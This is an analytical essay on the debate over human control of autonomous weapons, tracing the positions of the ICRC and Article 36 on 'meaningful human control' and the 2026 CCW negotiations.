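Human–machine interaction mainly means supervision. If an operator stopped nine out of ten wrong attacks in time, the expected number of wrong attacks on the busy road would fall from 3 to 0.3. According to the ICRC's 2019 paper, operators can have such an effect only if they are continuously aware of the situation and have enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls.

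Even with all three, operators may trust the machine too much, or feel that it has taken over their moral responsibility. Boulanin and colleagues attribute Patriot's two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 to the difficulty of regaining awareness of the situation in time. The commander of the Patriot systems described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators may also trust a machine too little and ignore correct information. The report's example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988.

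Effective supervision also takes many people. The report cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. A single vehicle with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of 100 such vehicles would need 201. Armed forces want autonomy partly because they hope to need fewer operators, so they are unlikely to accept this ratio for swarms.

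The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that they always alert the operator before attacking and leave enough time to intervene. This could work for a loitering munition that searches for hours. It is much less suitable for missile defence systems, which armed forces make autonomous because people react too slowly. Human control over those systems has to come mostly from the limits on targets, area and duration.

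### How much predictability is enough

In 2016 the ICRC asked what level of predictability and reliability was necessary, and in 2019 it still had no figure. If a car's software identifies a pedestrian with 94 per cent confidence, the ICRC asked, is that enough, or should the figure be 99.9 per cent? And how could anyone be certain of having reached 99.9 per cent, when any such figure is an estimate?

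Boulanin and colleagues propose that users must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in the specific environment. Schuller had defended a similar standard in Versoix. He thought a lower standard would encourage commanders to blame computers for violations, while a higher one would be unrealistic given the complexity of software and the confusion of battle. Lawyers are used to judging what is reasonable, but people can still disagree about how the standard applies. A 0.2 per cent chance of a wrong attack may seem reasonable if the weapon is protecting a crowded base, but less reasonable if the attack could wait until the road was empty.

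A numerical threshold would not solve the problem. A maximum error rate per vehicle would allow the three wrong attacks on the busy road, because the rate there is the same as on the quiet one. A maximum number of wrong attacks per operation would be easy to evade by dividing a long operation into short ones.

Weapons could also be judged against soldiers, who make mistakes too and for whom IHL sets no permitted error rate. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting recalled the battle of Fallujah in 2004, where US Marines had a split second to distinguish civilians from combatants. The speaker thought people might never be able to predict how a machine would respond there, but that it could wait longer than a soldier before attacking. If a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions, that would be a strong argument for using it. The ICRC could still object that no human had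 chosen the particular target.

Limits on targets, area and duration are easier to apply than a required level of predictability, because a commander can check whether a weapon has been active for ten minutes but cannot observe a probability. Someone still has to decide what duration and area are acceptable. Boulanin and colleagues say this depends on the weapon and its location, among other things, and a limit strict enough for the open sea could be far too loose in a town.

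## How the ICRC's notion relates to "meaningful human control"

The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 had already linked human control to limits on area and time in 2013, under the name "meaningful human control". It and the ICRC agreed on most of what control consists of, but disagreed on whether each attack needs its own human judgment and, for several years, on whether to ask for a ban.

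### The phrase and its premises

People spoke of human control over weapons before 2013, but Article 36 added the word "meaningful". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the phrase to Article 36's commentary on British policy. In November 2013 Article 36 brought the phrase to the CCW. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for the delegates, it asked them what constitutes "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

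Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in a paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting. He started from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the cue, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. He concluded that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial. Article 36 used "meaningful" as its label for that threshold, and Moyes did not claim to know exactly where it lies.

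The point about the button also applies to weapons outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. Article 36 would object if the remote operator of a sentry gun approved whatever the computer proposed. The ICRC discusses such trust in machines as a weakness in the supervision of autonomous weapons.

In 2013, Article 36 used sensor-fused artillery shells as an example of control over an existing weapon. Shells such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS search an area for a heat signature like that of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. A tractor, lorry or school bus might also match. The commander decides where the shell searches and knows how large the area is, but does not choose the vehicle. The shell has only a short time to find a target before it detonates or neutralises itself. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and the time short, the commander should know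 what else the shell might hit and can apply the law.

### Two lists of elements

By 2016, Article 36 had grouped the conditions for control into four key elements. The ICRC's background paper for the Versoix meeting listed five, and the two lists match closely.

| Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Predictability; reliability |
| Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use | Knowledge and accurate information about the weapon and the context of use |
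| Timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time | Human intervention during development, deployment and use |
| Accountability | Accountability |

This is partly because the ICRC drew on Article 36's work. In its background paper, the ICRC credited Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and cited it for the elements of reliable information, human action and accountability. Davison of the ICRC and Moyes of Article 36 had also both taken part in UNIDIR's May 2014 meeting on meaningful human control, and UNIDIR's own list of factors that shape control included predictability and limits on space and time. Article 36, in turn, supported its claim that machines do not apply the law by quoting a speaker at the ICRC's 2014 meeting, the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who had said that IHL is addressed only to human beings.

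The ICRC and Article 36 differ on intent and timing. Article 36 starts with what the commander wants to achieve, including the harm the commander wants to avoid, because it regards control as a way of making events match that intention. The ICRC's list does not include the intended outcome. The ICRC also includes human intervention during development, whereas Article 36 asks for "timely" judgment because information about a place goes out of date, and a programmer's decision made years before the attack would hardly be timely.

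The ICRC was flexible about the term. In a May 2014 presentation, Lawand asked states what "meaningful human control" was. Two years later the background paper, printed in the ICRC's report on the meeting, said that "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" control could be treated as synonyms "at this early stage of the debate". It then used "meaningful" for the rest of its discussion.

### What counts as one attack

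Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks as well as weapons, because IHL's targeting rules apply to each attack. But an attack can include several strikes on several objects. A commander who sends a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles in a small, well-known area can reasonably make one judgment about the whole group.

The difficulty begins when the vehicles are further apart, because the commander knows less about the area between them. Article 36 pointed out that the law does not define when one attack becomes several. An armed force with a weapon that can search for targets across a whole region might therefore call the whole operation one attack. It would make one legal judgment about an operation too large to foresee in detail, and the operation could seem lawful overall even if some strikes were unlawful. In the invented example of the busy road, a single judgment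 would cover six hours and 3,000 civilian vehicles.

Article 36 concluded that weapon reviews could not solve the problem by themselves. Reviewers assess a new weapon against the existing rules on attacks, but the weapon may lead states to interpret those rules more loosely. If states required meaningful control over each attack, they would have a reason to keep legal judgments specific.

This argument would hold however capable the machines became. But it does not establish how large an attack may be, and Moyes acknowledged that neither existing law nor the four elements did so. He thought the elements would at least make states discuss the question.

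The ICRC did not adopt the demand for control over individual attacks. In its background paper, the ICRC asked whether it was enough for a person to program a weapon within certain parameters and decide to deploy it, or whether someone must also judge each attack, but did not answer the question. The discussion in Versoix did not settle the matter, and the ICRC noted afterwards that it was still unclear whether the attack takes place when a person activates the weapon or only when the weapon uses force.

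The ICRC's 2025 position is that each strike is a separate attack beginning at activation. Under this position, a state cannot treat a hundred strikes as one attack, but a user may assess them all at the same moment. Article 36 held that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a human legal judgment in each case and some means of acting on that judgment in time.

If a weapon destroyed a radar and, an hour later, another one 50 km away, Article 36 would probably see two attacks and want a person to decide on the second when it came up. The ICRC's reasoning seems to allow a single decision at the start, provided the user could foresee both strikes well enough to assess each. Few users could do that over such a distance, so the two approaches would often lead to the same limits in practice.

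### "Control" and "judgment" in state policy

Many delegations at the CCW's first meeting in May 2014 thought Article 36's phrase could help them address autonomy, while others wanted to study it further, according to *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, an account by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supports a ban. Two military powers already had their own wordings.

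In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The promise is absolute, but its meaning depends on what counts as control, which Article 36 asked Britain to explain. In her 2016 London speech, Lawand described British doctrine in more modest terms. According to the ICRC, she said it ruled out fully autonomous weapons and called for "a degree of human involvement in decision making".

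The US Department of Defense preferred the word "judgment". Its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for verifying hardware and software and running realistic tests.

A person can exercise judgment and then have no control over the weapon, as with the CAPTOR torpedo. The American wording, which refers to "judgment", can accommodate such a weapon more easily than a demand for control during operation can. UNIDIR considered "judgment" a more passive term than "control".

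The Biden administration's 2023 version of the directive, which also relies on human judgment, was still the latest public text in late September 2026. President Trump had ordered an update within 90 days that June, but the government had not published one, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays *The Washington Post*.

### The dispute over "meaningful"

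Critics complained that "meaningful" was too vague to be useful. UNIDIR found the concept helpful on the whole but called the word "inherently subjective". Some people would take the phrase to require an operator's approval of every target, and others would take it to mean that good design and reliable performance are enough. One participant in Versoix wanted to drop the adjective, arguing that human control is either present or absent. The example of the fire button answers this well, because an operator who approves every shot without understanding any of them can veto the weapon's use but has very little control over it.

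Moyes replied to the critics that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states defined the control they meant. He still preferred "meaningful", partly because "appropriate" ties the standard to the context and "effective" ties it to the outcome. He suspected that some diplomats disliked "meaningful human control" because no state had proposed it.

He was right that a different adjective would not tell a commander what to do. A vague term can also be useful in law. As UNIDIR pointed out, IHL treaties refer to "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them. But this shows only that "meaningful" is no worse than the alternatives, and any attempt to define it revives the disagreement. The analyst Paul Scharre observed in 2014 that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one set of minimum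 standards proposed at that year's CCW meeting. States that own such weapons have a reason to prefer an undefined phrase.

The argument about adjectives also drew attention away from the end of the phrase, "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noticed that people were leaving those words out and speaking of control over weapon systems, or over their critical functions. An off switch might give someone control over a weapon system, but it would not mean that anyone had judged a particular attack.

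### From no ban to two proposed prohibitions

Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and in 2013 it wanted a pre-emptive ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons. In 2016 it proposed defining "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as weapons that have some autonomy and operate "without the necessary forms of human control". A well-supervised missile defence system would not meet that definition, so states could ban all lethal autonomous weapons systems and still keep it. A ban on all autonomous weapons in the ICRC's broader sense would also prohibit missile defences.

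The difference in definitions helps to explain how Lawand could agree with Article 36 on so much and still tell the campaigners in London that the ICRC was not calling for a ban. According to the ICRC's account of the speech, it was not calling for a moratorium at that time either. The ICRC wanted states to work out first what human control required. Reaching Critical Will reported that several governments had endorsed a ban at the first CCW meeting, but most preferred to continue the discussion before choosing a course.

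In May 2021, after Lawand had left the Arms Unit, the ICRC called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict all others. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons made predictability, one of the 2016 elements, a legal threshold. The proposed ban on weapons that target people is based more on the ethical arguments about human agency and dignity, and in one respect it is stricter than Article 36's 2016 concept. It would prohibit an autonomous weapon that attacked soldiers in a small area for ten minutes while a well-informed operator watched, even though such a weapon might count as being under meaningful human control.

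The ICRC had argued for human control for years, but it later told the UN Secretary-General that a treaty need not name "human control" as a requirement. This follows from the 2021 proposals, because if a treaty limits targets, area and duration and requires supervision, states that comply will keep control without having to agree on what "human control" means. They also could not satisfy the treaty by declaring that their software was a form of human control. However, specific rules may not cover a weapon that nobody foresaw, whereas a general requirement of the kind Article 36 wanted would.

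However, the phrase still usefully describes the aim. On 18 November 2026 the ICRC urged states to act "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". By then it had adopted Article 36's word "meaningful", but the headline again did not mention individual attacks.

### The negotiations of 2026

On 28 August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the critical elements of a legally binding instrument. A week later the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus its own set of elements for an instrument. Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Like the ICRC's definition, this depends on what the human does, but it also requires the engagement to result in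 loss of life, which the ICRC's definition does not.

Sari also points out that the description covers loose networks of sensors, software and weapons. The tasks of identifying and attacking a target may shift between parts of a network from one moment to the next. This makes it harder to say exactly what a person would have to control.

More than 70 states backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), up from the 42 that backed a similar statement a year earlier. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations from.

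According to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text during the final 15 hours and removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Tan adds that they cut a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before a strike. This account comes from documents that *The Washington Post* saw and from three people with knowledge of the talks. If it is accurate, the two governments removed the elements on which Article 36 and the ICRC agreed most closely, along with a safeguard that resembled Article 36's requirement of human judgment over each attack.

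The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide whether to begin negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

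By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the majority had given up its demand that the instrument be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". States dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with government experts to report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and what it must contain.

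Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. The British government had promised in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control, so a state can evidently affirm the principle and still oppose a treaty that would hold it to a particular version.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 3 December its law and policy blog again discussed one of the two prohibitions proposed in 2021. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
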